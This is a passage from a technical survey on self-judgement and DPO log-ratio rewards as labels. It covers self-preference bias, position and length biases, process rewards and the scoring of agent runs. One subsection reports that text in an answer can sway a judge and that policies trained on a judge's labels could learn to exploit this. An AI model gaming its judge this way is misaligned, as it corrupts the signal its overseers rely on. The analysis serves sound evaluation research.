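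*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty. The paper proves that a penalty can prevent displacement only if the function that defines it has its minimum where the policy's probability is at least as high as the reference model's, but it does not prove that this condition is sufficient. The resulting method, SquaredPO, performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks with less displacement, mainly in tests with one model and one dataset. The log-ratio formula follows from the KL penalty, so a policy trained with a different penalty has a different implicit reward, and the plain log-ratio may no longer rank answers as intended.

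## Where self-judgement ranks wrongly

A model that judges its own answers can rank them wrongly because it favours some for reasons other than quality, or because it can't tell which is right. These causes are easy to confuse, especially in research on *self-preference*, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants.

### Self-preference and deserved wins

Interest in self-preference grew after Panickssery, Bowman and Feng published *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* in 2024. They had models judge news summaries and tested *self-recognition*, the ability to tell one's own text from others'. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more it favoured them. But a strong model should usually prefer its own summary to a weaker model's, and the study did not compare the models' choices with human judgements.

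Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, added that comparison. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of conversations in which people chose between two models' answers, and had eight models judge pairs that included their own answers. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when people preferred GPT-4's answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. This 52-point gap was the largest among the eight models.

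An unbiased judge can also show a large difference on this measure. Suppose a model's answer really is better in 90% of pairs, and people pick the worse answer in a random 10% of pairs. People then prefer the other answer in 18% of pairs, and half of those choices are mistakes. A perfect judge would agree with people on 99% of the pairs where they preferred the model's answer and 50% of the rest, a difference of 49 points. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of the pairs, so noise in the human choices could explain much of its score.

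### Answers with a known solution

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) avoids noisy labels by using mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The paper separates deserved votes from harmful ones by looking at pairs with exactly one correct answer.

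The strong models were usually right when they chose their own answers. When Qwen2.5 72B did so on such pairs, it was right 97% of the time on MATH500 and 84% on MMLU. The 3B version was right 84% of the time on MATH500 and 41% on MMLU.

When the judge's own answer was wrong and the opponent's was right, Qwen2.5 72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500, compared with 57.5% for the 3B version. The 86% is an average over seven opponents. The rate was 100% against five of them, 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral-Small. A weak opponent rarely solves a problem that a 72B model gets wrong, so some of the 100% rates probably come from only a few problems.

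### A control for hard questions

A vote for one's own wrong answer need not come from self-preference. If a model can't solve a problem, it may find any plausible wrong answer convincing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If $s(a, b)$ is the probability that the judge prefers $a$ to $b$, the self-preference on one question is

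$$s(\text{own wrong answer},\, \text{right answer}) - s(\text{another model's wrong answer},\, \text{right answer})$$

A replication of four earlier studies with this control, using 37,448 comparisons, found that only 10.4% of the self-preference measured by the original methods remained. About half of the individual results lost statistical significance. On the news summaries from the 2024 study, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own.

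A bias does remain in some larger models. The table combines judging accuracy on MMLU from Chen, Wei and colleagues with the controlled results from Roytburg and colleagues:

| Judge | Judging accuracy | Votes for its own wrong answer | Excess over another model's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47.3% | 53.9% | 2.8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.6% | 52.8% | 10.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 72.4% | 60.0% | 12.9 points |
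| Qwen2.5 32B | 76.2% | 67.6% | 17.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.1% | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 53.2% | 18.7% | −12.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.1% | 46.8% | 7.3 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.8% | 65.4% | 23.3 points |

Larger models are better judges overall, but they also favour their own mistakes more. Because they make fewer mistakes, there are fewer cases where this bias can do harm. The bias also depends on the task. In mathematics, all four Llama models had a slightly negative excess, while Qwen2.5 72B had an excess of 20 points, though that figure is based on only 20 problems.

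The two papers seem to disagree about written reasoning. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it cut Qwen2.5 7B's votes for its own wrong mathematics answers from 57% to 19%. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects with the control in place, and Qwen models often showed more self-preference with reasoning. Both results can be true if reasoning helps a judge catch mistakes in anyone's answer, because the judge then makes fewer errors but need not treat its own mistakes and other models' mistakes more equally. The total number of errors matters more for labelling, so reasoning is still useful in mathematics.

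### When both answers are the model's own

In self-labelling, the policy usually wrote both answers, so a preference for its own work doesn't favour either one. The percentages above therefore don't translate directly into wrong labels. They matter more when a developer mixes the policy's answers with answers from people or other models.

A judge may accept a wrong answer because it would make the same mistake itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges inflate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason, and that the effect was strongest for models from the same provider. A policy that judges its own samples is an even closer match, so if 12 of its 16 answers contain the same mistake, it may well rank one of those 12 first.

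The judge may also favour whichever answer is more typical of its own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges whether they had written each output, then split each judge's own outputs into those it recognised and those it didn't. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, self-preference was much stronger for the recognised outputs. If this also holds between two samples from one policy, the more recognisable sample has an advantage. However, recognisable outputs may differ from the rest in other ways, so the result doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

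### The perplexity account

Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour familiar text, whoever wrote it. They measure familiarity by *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds each token easy to predict:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log \pi(y \mid x)\right)$$

In the earlier worked example, answer A had an average log-likelihood of −1.0 per token and answer B had −1.2. Their perplexities are 2.7 and 3.3, so this account predicts that the model will lean towards A.

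One study grouped Chatbot Arena pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers and compared the judge's choices with people's. People tended to prefer the answer with lower perplexity, and four of the six open models did so more strongly. For most of the models, the pattern was about the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity under that model, which would explain why it appears to favour itself.

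The test left out GPT-4, the judge with the largest measured bias, because its token probabilities were unavailable. Later Llama models also favoured low-perplexity answers, although the dataset had no human votes on the models' own answers.

Newer evidence suggests that perplexity is only part of the explanation. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions in different languages. The difference in perplexity had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, so it accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation. At equal perplexity, the judge M-Prometheus-14B still tended to prefer English answers to Chinese ones. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* also found self-preference among the quarter of outputs with the lowest perplexity. For these outputs, the self-preference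 ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on the medical benchmark HealthBench.

### Whether the two signals share their errors

If familiar text sways the judge, then self-judgement depends partly on $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which is also half of the log-ratio. The errors of the two signals therefore need not be independent. How much they overlap depends on where the familiarity comes from. The average log-likelihood splits into two parts:

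$$\frac{\log \pi(y \mid x)}{|y|} = \frac{\Delta_\pi(y)}{|y|} + \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

A model's familiarity with an answer, measured as log-probability per token, is the sum of the log-ratio, which comes from preference training, and the reference model's own log-probability. For answer A, these are 0.15 and −1.15, which sum to −1.00. For answer B, they are 0.20 and −1.40, which sum to −1.20. A is more familiar overall, but only because the reference model already gave it a higher probability. The log-ratio subtracts that earlier familiarity, so if a judge overrates A for this reason, the log-ratio does not necessarily make the same error.

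Familiarity from preference training affects both the log-ratio reward and the model's verbal judgement. Suppose DPO has made bulleted lists much more likely, even where they don't help. Lists then have a higher log-ratio and a lower perplexity, so both signals may overrate them.

There appears to be no published measurement of how often one model's log-ratio and verbal judgement are wrong on the same labelled pairs. Zhou and colleagues came closest, but their disagreement rates can't show it, because a judge near chance disagrees with any signal about half the time. Other work compares verbal judgement with likelihood alone:

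- Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, asked Gemma-2-2B short questions, such as what kind of thing a poodle is, and then asked it whether a given answer was correct. The correlation between the answer's log-odds and those of "Yes" was 0.76 on categories and 0.58 on word substitutions. Among wrong answers alone, it was still 0.45 and 0.37, so the model was more willing to accept the mistakes it was more likely to make.
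- Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, tested longer answers. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.16 for instruction-following and 0.34 for code.

The lower figures are more relevant to labelling because they come from comparing answers to the same prompt. The 2025 figures pool different questions, some of which are easier both to answer and to judge.

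The 2026 paper also explains why likelihood and judgement should differ. Helium and oganesson are both noble gases, so a good judge accepts both, but a model asked for an example will nearly always write "helium". For an idealised agent whose answers and verdicts follow from the same beliefs, the paper proves that

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1 - p_V(y)} = \frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)} \cdot r(y)$$

Here $p_V$ is the probability of accepting answer $y$, $p_G$ is the probability of writing it when asked for a correct answer, and $p_{G'}$ is the probability of writing it when asked for an incorrect one. The factor $r$ should be close to 1 if correctness doesn't affect how often the agent uses a particular wording. Dividing by $p_{G'}$ then removes the advantage of common answers.

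The judge's log-odds are therefore close to a difference of two log-probabilities, the same form as the log-ratio. Subtracting the answer's log-probability without the prompt raised the correlation with the verdict from 0.16 to 0.44 on instruction-following, but lowered it from 0.34 to 0.22 on code. Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues did not try a DPO reference model as the denominator, so their results don't show whether a verdict tracks the log-ratio better than it tracks raw likelihood.

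Other research gives a reason to expect the two signals to share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. The two kinds agreed with each other more than their agreement with human labels would predict, and the language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model. Some of these apparent errors may reflect disagreement among the human raters. But if separately built judges fail on the same items, two signals from one set of weights probably do too. A developer can check this by counting the labelled pairs that both signals get wrong. If the signals had error rates of 30% and 35% and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10.5% of pairs, so a clearly higher share would suggest shared errors.

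### Position

Averaging over both orders cancels a constant position bias. Suppose quality adds $q$ to the log-odds of choosing answer A, and coming first adds $b$ to the log-odds of choosing either answer. The judge then chooses A with probability $\sigma(q+b)$ when A comes first and $\sigma(q-b)$ when it comes second. The average is above 50% exactly when $q$ is positive, however large $b$ is. With $q = 0.4$ and $b = 1.2$, the probabilities are 83% and 31%, and their average of 57% correctly favours A.

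The developer has to average the probabilities, because combining the two verdicts would make this pair a tie. Averaging still can't fully correct a bias that varies with the answers, such as a preference for the first answer only when it is long.

Recent papers often correct for position without reporting how large the effect was. Chen, Wei and colleagues count two conflicting verdicts as a tie. Zhou, Luo and colleagues average accuracy over both orders, except for GPT-5.1, which they ran in one order only to save money. Neither method shows how often a current judge's verdict changes when the order is swapped.

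### Length, language and confidence

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* reports that self-preference grew with the length of the judge's own output on medical questions and code, possibly because long outputs are harder to check. A judge can also favour the longer of two answers from the same policy. When Zhou and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on its own verbal judgements, its average answer grew from 1,549 to 2,871 characters over three rounds. Their combined method, SCIR, subtracts a length penalty from the model's preference scores. Removing the penalty in the last round raised the average answer length from 1,941 to 2,083 characters.

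Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that when a question was in English, most judges favoured an English answer over one in another language, regardless of which was correct. When both answers were in the same language, judges were most accurate in European languages and least accurate in Swahili and Yoruba. The gap between languages was smallest in subjects such as mathematics and engineering. Developers of multilingual models should therefore check a judge's accuracy separately for each language.

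The clearest measurements of how confident wording affects rankings come from scalar reward models. *One Bias After Another* added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, and the accuracy of five models fell by 22.6% on average. The models also preferred a direct wrong answer to a hedged wrong one. Prompted judges may behave differently, especially if the rubric rewards honest uncertainty. A developer can test a judge by adding the same hedge to the correct answer in a set of labelled pairs.

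### What debiasing training recovers

In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained judge models in three stages to ignore the position, length and formatting of answers. The model first learns to apply rubrics from examples. DPO then teaches it to prefer sound judgements over ones swayed by changes in order, length or format. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it when the scores it gives answers separately are consistent with its comparisons of them.

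The table shows agreement with the reference labels on three test sets:

| Judge | PandaLM | JudgeLM | FairJudge-Benchmark-1K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.6% | 73.8% | 66.4% |
| Without the debiasing stage | 75.7% | 77.6% | 68.2% |
| All three stages | 76.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% |

Debiasing adds between 1.1 and 3.4 points. The gain is largest on the paper's own benchmark, which comes from the same data pipeline as the training examples. On PandaLM, which has human labels and is the most independent test, most of the improvement comes from the other stages. These overall scores don't show how much each bias fell.

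This training needs labelled examples of judging, so the model's self-judgement then depends on outside help. A developer with such labels could also use them to improve the preference data for the log-ratio. Averaging over both orders is an easier first step because it needs no labels.

### When the judge lacks the ability

A judge that can't recognise the right answer can rank wrongly even if it has no biases. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that models better at a task were also better at judging it. Across the eleven judges, the correlation between task accuracy and judging accuracy was 0.80 on MATH500, 0.71 on MMLU and 0.90 on MBPP+.

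This relationship across models doesn't guarantee good judgement on any particular problem. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 72B chose correctly in 92% of the pairs with one correct answer. But when only the other model was correct, it chose its own wrong answer 86% of the time. Its high overall accuracy comes mainly from problems it had solved itself.

Accuracy also falls when the competing answer comes from a stronger model. On programming tasks, the same judge was right on 91% of pairs when the competing answer came from Mistral 7B, but on 42% when it came from GPT-4o. Ties count as errors here, so the judge may not have preferred the wrong answer more often than the right one.

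Self-labelling often involves an even finer distinction, because both answers come from the same policy. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) sampled four answers to each of 24 prompts from Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4.1-mini scored them, and the stronger GPT-5.2 provided reference scores. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.70 across all answers but only 0.29 among answers to the same prompt, and GPT-4.1-mini's scores tied in 69.4% of comparisons.

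The judge could identify which prompts had received good answers, but it was less reliable at picking the best answer to each prompt, which is what labelling requires. The sample is small and the judge was not the model that wrote the answers, but a developer should still measure accuracy within prompts before trusting a high overall correlation.

Stronger models do have an advantage as judges on some very hard questions. *UQ* (2025), a benchmark of questions without known answers, found that as models improved, their ability to check another model's answers to hard questions grew faster than their ability to answer them. The best answerer was not always the best checker. For example, OpenAI's o3 was better at checking answers than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

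A policy that labels its own answers probably learns most from problems it solves only some of the time. It makes few mistakes to learn from on problems it nearly always solves, and when it nearly always fails, correct answers are rare and the judge is likely to reject them. The log-ratio can rank answers that the policy can't write, as in the Hamiltonian cycle experiment. But that experiment required training on labelled routes, and the 13B log-ratios were close to chance on RM-Bench's mathematics and code.

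### Answers that influence the judge

A judge reads the answer, so text in the answer can affect the verdict without making the answer better. For example, a claim of expert approval might make a weak argument look stronger. Chen, Wei and colleagues discuss earlier work in which a fixed output, unrelated to the question, achieved top win rates on automatic benchmarks. Policies trained on a judge's labels could learn to include such text, even if nobody intends it.

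The log-ratio is computed from token probabilities, not from a verdict by the model, so a sentence addressed to a judge can't change the score by persuading the model to choose a different option. The sentence can still change the score because its own tokens have log-ratios and it alters the probabilities of the tokens that follow. If the policy and the reference model respond to the sentence in the same way, these effects cancel. But if preference training made confident assurances more likely, adding one could raise the answer's log-ratio even when the assurance is false.

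The log-ratio is therefore probably less vulnerable to direct instructions, but still vulnerable to any wording its training favoured. There seems to be no direct comparison of the two signals on this point. A simple test would add the same irrelevant sentence to the worse answer in each labelled pair and count how often each signal's ranking changes.

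## Scoring single steps and agent runs

So far, both signals have given each answer a single score. That is too coarse for a long solution, where one wrong step can spoil many good ones, and for an *agent*, a model that works through a task over many turns by calling tools and reading the replies. Both signals can score single steps instead. The log-ratio splits into one term per token, and a judge can give a verdict on each step when prompted to.

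### One term per token

A log-probability is a sum over tokens, so the log-ratio reward is too:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)}$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt and the answer up to token $t$. A developer who has computed the log-ratio already has these terms. Their meaning is less obvious because DPO's labels apply only to whole answers.

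Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, worked this out by treating every token as a decision with its own reward $r(s_t, y_t)$. For the optimal policy $\pi^*$, they showed that

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

The *value* $V^*(s)$ is the optimal policy's expected remaining reward after text $s$, minus its expected KL penalty over the rest of the answer. It is zero once the answer is complete. Each term therefore measures the reward for the token plus the change in value from adding it.

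Suppose a solution earns 1 if its final answer is right and 0 otherwise. Its value is 0.5 at the start, 0.7 after a good first step and 0.1 after an arithmetic slip in the second, and its final answer is wrong. The three steps score 0.2, −0.6 and −0.1, so the slip is easy to find even though the only label was "wrong". The scores add up to −0.5, which is the solution's reward of 0 minus its starting value. The intermediate values always cancel in this sum, so the only value left is $V^*(s_1)$, which equals the $\beta \log Z(x)$ of the original derivation and is the same for every answer to the prompt.

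The cancellation works only if the text so far and the chosen token determine the next state. They do when a model writes alone, because adding a token to a text gives exactly one longer text.

There is little evidence that trained models behave this way. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia 2.8B to summarise forum posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the "entry level position" to a "management position". The wrong tokens stood out in the scores, and the other tokens' scores changed little. This example illustrates the behaviour but does not measure accuracy.

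They also tested beam search, which keeps several likely partial answers as the model writes and in theory searches for the highest reward. Keeping five raised the win rate by 10 to 15%. Keeping more made the summaries much longer and worse, so the reward signal is unreliable under heavy search.

The term's average over tokens sampled from the reference model is $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so this average is negative wherever training changed the distribution. A negative term therefore doesn't prove that a token is wrong, and comparing steps with each other is safer than treating zero as the border between right and wrong.

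### Step scores from outcome labels

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution. Training one normally requires a label for every step. Developers can pay people to label the steps, or estimate the labels by sampling several completions from each step and counting how many reach the right answer. A single ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 completions.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, did without step labels. They trained a log-ratio to separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, then scored each step by adding up the log-ratios of its tokens. Their justification concerns the running total $q_t$ up to token $t$:

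$$q_t = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_{t+1})}\left[e^{r(y)/\beta}\right]$$

Here $r(y)$ is the log-ratio reward of the finished solution. The running total is a kind of average of that reward over all the ways the reference model might finish. It approaches the ordinary average when $\beta$ is large and the maximum when $\beta$ is small. The experiments used $\beta = 0.05$, which can put the running total close to the maximum. If correct solutions had a reward of 1 and incorrect ones a reward of 0, a partial solution that the reference model completes correctly 1% of the time would still get 0.77.

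Like the log-ratio itself, the equation applies even when the policy is poor. If the log-ratio overrates some kind of wrong solution, its step scores do too.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They then used its step scores to choose among 4, 16 or 64 solutions from each of three models, ranking each solution by its lowest-scoring step. Average accuracy on MATH-500 was 50.4% with a log-ratio trained by DPO and 47.8% with their version of the completion-sampling method. A log-ratio trained with cross-entropy, which doesn't need pairs, reached 48.4%, and the sampling method used almost 39 times as much compute. Accuracy depended on the loss, and with KTO, another preference loss, it was 45.7%, no better than the 45.8% from ranking by the untrained model's likelihood.

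Adding step labels did not improve the results, but those labels came from the noisy sampling method. The tests also measured how well the scores selected whole solutions, so they are only indirect evidence that the scores can locate an incorrect step. After DPO, the scoring model solved only 25.8% of the problems itself, down from 45.2%, which shows, as with the Hamiltonian cycles, that a model can rank answers well without being able to write them.

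In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used these step scores in reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, starts the policy and a separate scoring model from the same checkpoint. In each round, the policy writes four solutions per problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code. The scoring model learns from those outcomes, and the policy learns from both the outcomes and the token scores.

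After 240 training steps, a 7B policy averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained on outcomes alone. It needed 40% as many steps to reach the same training reward, though each step took 680 seconds instead of 531.

The scoring model had to keep learning. Cui and colleagues trained one in advance on 500,000 extra solutions and then left it fixed. It started out accurate but got worse as the policy changed, while scoring models updated every round got better. A fixed log-ratio can therefore go out of date, and PRIME prevents this by updating the scoring model with new labels from an outside check.

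*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reviews PURE, a later method that uses the lowest step score instead of the sum of future step scores. Summing lets errors accumulate, and the policy can exploit steps with falsely high scores. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the log-ratio to agents, with the previous policy as the reference. It trains the scoring model on comparisons between whole runs, whereas PRIME needs outcomes that are either right or wrong.

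Other researchers still train step scorers directly. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) estimates the worth of each action from the average return of the runs that contain it. It then keeps the new policy close to the previous one, because the scorer learned from the previous policy's runs. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) trains its scorer by contrasting steps, and reports that precise step labels are still hard to get.

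### When tools and users reply

An agent's next state isn't fixed by what it writes. After it searches for flights, the text also contains the search results, which could have been different. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, worked out what the log-ratio measures in this case. Let $a_t$ be the agent's next token. For the optimal policy, the reward of that token is

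$$r(s_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} + V^*(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s_{t+1})\right]$$

The expectation is over the possible replies. The values no longer cancel along the run, because one step subtracts the *expected* value of the next state and the following step adds the value of the state that actually occurred. This leaves the starting value plus, for each reply, the amount by which it was better or worse than expected. That amount can't be computed from the two models' probabilities, so the total log-ratio no longer equals the run's reward up to a constant.

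Suppose an agent's flight search is equally likely to find a seat, which gives a value of 0.9, or no seat, which gives 0.3, so the value before the search is 0.6. The search call scores zero whichever result comes back, although the result raises or lowers the value by 0.3.

Moving the value terms to the other side gives a quantity that the log-ratio does measure exactly:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = A^*(s,a)$$

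Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ plus the expected value of the next state. The difference is the *advantage*, or how much better the action is than the policy's average in the same situation. Oh and colleagues call it the *progress advantage*. It leaves out the difficulty of the situation and the luck of the reply, as a developer would want when scoring a step. It is less suitable for predicting whether a run succeeds, because success depends partly on luck.

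More precisely, $V^*$ is the average value minus the KL penalty, so the policy's own actions score above zero on average wherever training changed the distribution. Long runs can therefore build up high totals, as long answers do.

### Choosing the best of eight runs

Oh and colleagues tested the signal with public checkpoints from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. They used the final model as the policy and usually the base model as the reference, and did no further training.

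In the first test, each method picked one of eight runs on four benchmarks. BFCL tests tool calls over several turns, WebShop simulates online shopping, AgentDojo contains office, banking and travel tasks, and the Airline part of τ²-bench simulates customer service. The table shows average success rates:

| Method of choosing a run | Gemma 4 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | 38.8% | 62.1% |
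| Self-Certainty | 29.0% | 51.5% |
| DeepConf, last step | 31.4% | 53.2% |
| DeepConf, least confident steps | 27.4% | 55.8% |
| ThinkPRM 14B | 33.6% | 54.9% |
| ThinkPRM 7B | 30.9% | 52.2% |
| WildReward 8B | 33.1% | 54.8% |
| Average of the eight runs | 33.1% | 54.7% |
| Single run without random sampling | 33.4% | 54.6% |
| Perfect choice | 45.4% | 67.5% |

Self-Certainty and DeepConf measure the policy's confidence from its own probabilities, without a reference model. WildReward is a reward model trained on conversations with users, and ThinkPRM is a verifier that was trained on mathematics and writes a critique of each step. Only the log-ratio did clearly better than a single run for both models.

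All of its gain over the single run came from WebShop and Airline. On WebShop, it raised Qwen3.5's success rate from 21% to 42%. It matched the single run on BFCL and did 3 to 5 points worse on AgentDojo, because random sampling there produced worse runs to choose from.

Oh and colleagues also used runs from Qwen2.5 7B to compare the log-ratio with AgentPRM, a step scorer trained on WebShop itself. The log-ratio scored 35% and AgentPRM 33%, a difference of only two tasks out of 100.

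### Predicting success

The second test was to predict whether a run had succeeded, using one run per task from the Airline and Retail parts of τ²-bench. The predictors included Claude Sonnet 4.6, a proprietary Anthropic model prompted to judge each run after reading it. Sonnet was a strong outside judge of other models' runs, so its results don't show how well a policy can judge itself.

The measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen successful run scores higher than a randomly chosen failed one. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5.

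| Domain | Policy | Log-ratio | Sonnet 4.6 | Self-Certainty | WildReward 8B | ThinkPRM 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | Gemma 4 4B | 0.865 | 0.615 | 0.840 | 0.312 | 0.426 |
| Airline | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.642 | 0.540 | 0.655 |
| Airline | Qwen3 14B | 0.739 | 0.519 | 0.663 | 0.314 | 0.292 |
| Airline | Olmo 3 7B | 0.799 | 0.715 | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.708 |
| Retail | Gemma 4 4B | 0.690 | 0.852 | 0.397 | 0.643 | 0.573 |
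| Retail | Qwen3.5 9B | 0.678 | 0.899 | 0.366 | 0.468 | 0.610 |
| Retail | Qwen3 14B | 0.715 | 0.864 | 0.608 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| Retail | Olmo 3 7B | 0.664 | 0.656 | 0.392 | 0.584 | 0.544 |

On Retail, the judge was far better for three of the four policies. Retail tasks often end in one tool call that determines the outcome, such as a return or an exchange, and a judge can probably compare that call with the customer's request. Airline tasks are more like negotiations, where success depends on the whole conversation.

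The Airline figures are uncertain because there were only 50 tasks. Qwen3 14B solved 12% of them, or six, and the 95% interval for its log-ratio runs from 0.44 to 0.96. Oh and colleagues don't claim a statistically significant lead in general.

The log-ratio can come from models other than the one that acted. The Gemma pair scored Qwen3.5's Airline runs with an AUROC of 0.754, at least as high as that of Qwen3.5's own pair. This supports using open models to score a closed agent's runs, provided the developer has the full text of those runs.

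### Optimality, reference and aggregation

The advantage equation holds only for a policy that is optimal for the KL-penalised objective with that particular reference. Outsiders usually can't check this for a public model, because developers rarely publish all the training details and intermediate checkpoints.

Many reinforcement learning methods use clipping instead of a KL penalty. Clipping limits how much an update can gain from changing a token's probability. Oh and colleagues argue that this has a similar effect, and prove that the KL divergence stays below about $\varepsilon^2/2$ if every probability ratio to the reference stays within $\varepsilon$ of 1. But standard clipping compares the policy with its version from just before the update, so the policy can still move far from the original reference over many updates. Staying close to the reference also wouldn't make a policy optimal.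 For public models, the theory is therefore a reason to try the signal, but experiments have to show whether it works.

The reference model must differ from the policy enough to give a clear contrast between good and bad actions, but not so much that general differences in style and format hide that contrast. *Dr. SoW* found a similar pattern for whole answers.

Oh and colleagues showed in a controlled experiment how much the right reference can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, then used the log-ratio to choose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. In Sokoban, where every move has a fixed result, the log-ratio picked a successful attempt every time when computed with the true reference. With the base model as a substitute, it beat random choice by only 4.1 points. A reference made by averaging the weights of the base and trained models recovered about 60%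 of the difference.

In FrozenLake, where a move succeeds only 80% of the time, all three references gave a similar improvement and stayed far below a perfect choice, as the equations predict, since the log-ratio can't measure luck. Averaging weights isn't a reliable fix. For Qwen3.5 on Airline, it mostly made predictions worse, while TIES, a more careful merging method, improved them over a wide range of settings.

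The choice of aggregation rule may be the biggest reason for caution about the reported numbers. Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining token scores into step scores and step scores into a score for the run. For Airline predictions, the best rule took the highest token score in each step and averaged these over the steps. For Retail, it took the lowest token score in the last step. The tables above use the best rule for each setting, but a developer wouldn't know in advance which rule that was.

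The log-ratio still had the best average rank of eight methods at choosing runs when each application used one fixed rule. It fell to second at predicting success, with an average rank of 3.75 against 2.00 for the Sonnet judge. Even the fixed rules were based on results from the same benchmarks, and the paper gives two different rules for choosing runs. A developer should therefore pick the rule using separate labelled runs.

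### Finding the faulty step

The third test measured how well methods could find the step that ruined a run. It used Who & When, a set of 184 failed runs by teams of GPT-4o agents, each labelled with the earliest decisive error. The log-ratio method selected the step with the lowest score. On runs from a hand-designed team, it performed nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained on 2,500 failed runs with step labels. The general-purpose trained reward models did poorly. The test didn't include the Sonnet judge, so the judge's success on Retail doesn't show that it can locate an error.

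ThinkPRM is the closest to a verbal step judge in these experiments, since it is prompted to critique every step and give a verdict on it. It often did worse than chance at predicting success on Airline. But it was trained to check mathematics, not airline policy, so a general model with a judging prompt may not fail in the same way.

Models can also judge their own reasoning steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models, in which one model writes a chain of reasoning and evaluates it. It also covers Self-PRM, a study in which models developed a similar ability during reinforcement learning. These systems show that a model's own step judgements can serve as a training signal, but an improvement in training doesn't measure how often the model picked out the right step. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025) describes ProcessBench, which has expert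 labels for individual reasoning steps and can be used to measure this directly.

A judge and the log-ratio may score a step differently without either being wrong. Cui and colleagues point out that an incorrect step can help a solution by ruling out a dead end. A judge asked whether each step is correct should reject it, while the log-ratio may reward it for improving the solution's prospects. A true but irrelevant remark would pass the judge but have a log-ratio close to zero. A developer can bring the two scores closer by asking the judge whether the step makes progress.

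No published work seems to compare one model's log-ratio with its own verbal verdicts on the same labelled steps. ProcessBench would suit such a test if the model's reference checkpoint is public. The judge should be asked about correctness and progress in separate prompts, because the correctness prompt better matches the expert labels and the progress prompt better matches the log-ratio.

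## What happens when a model trains on its own labels

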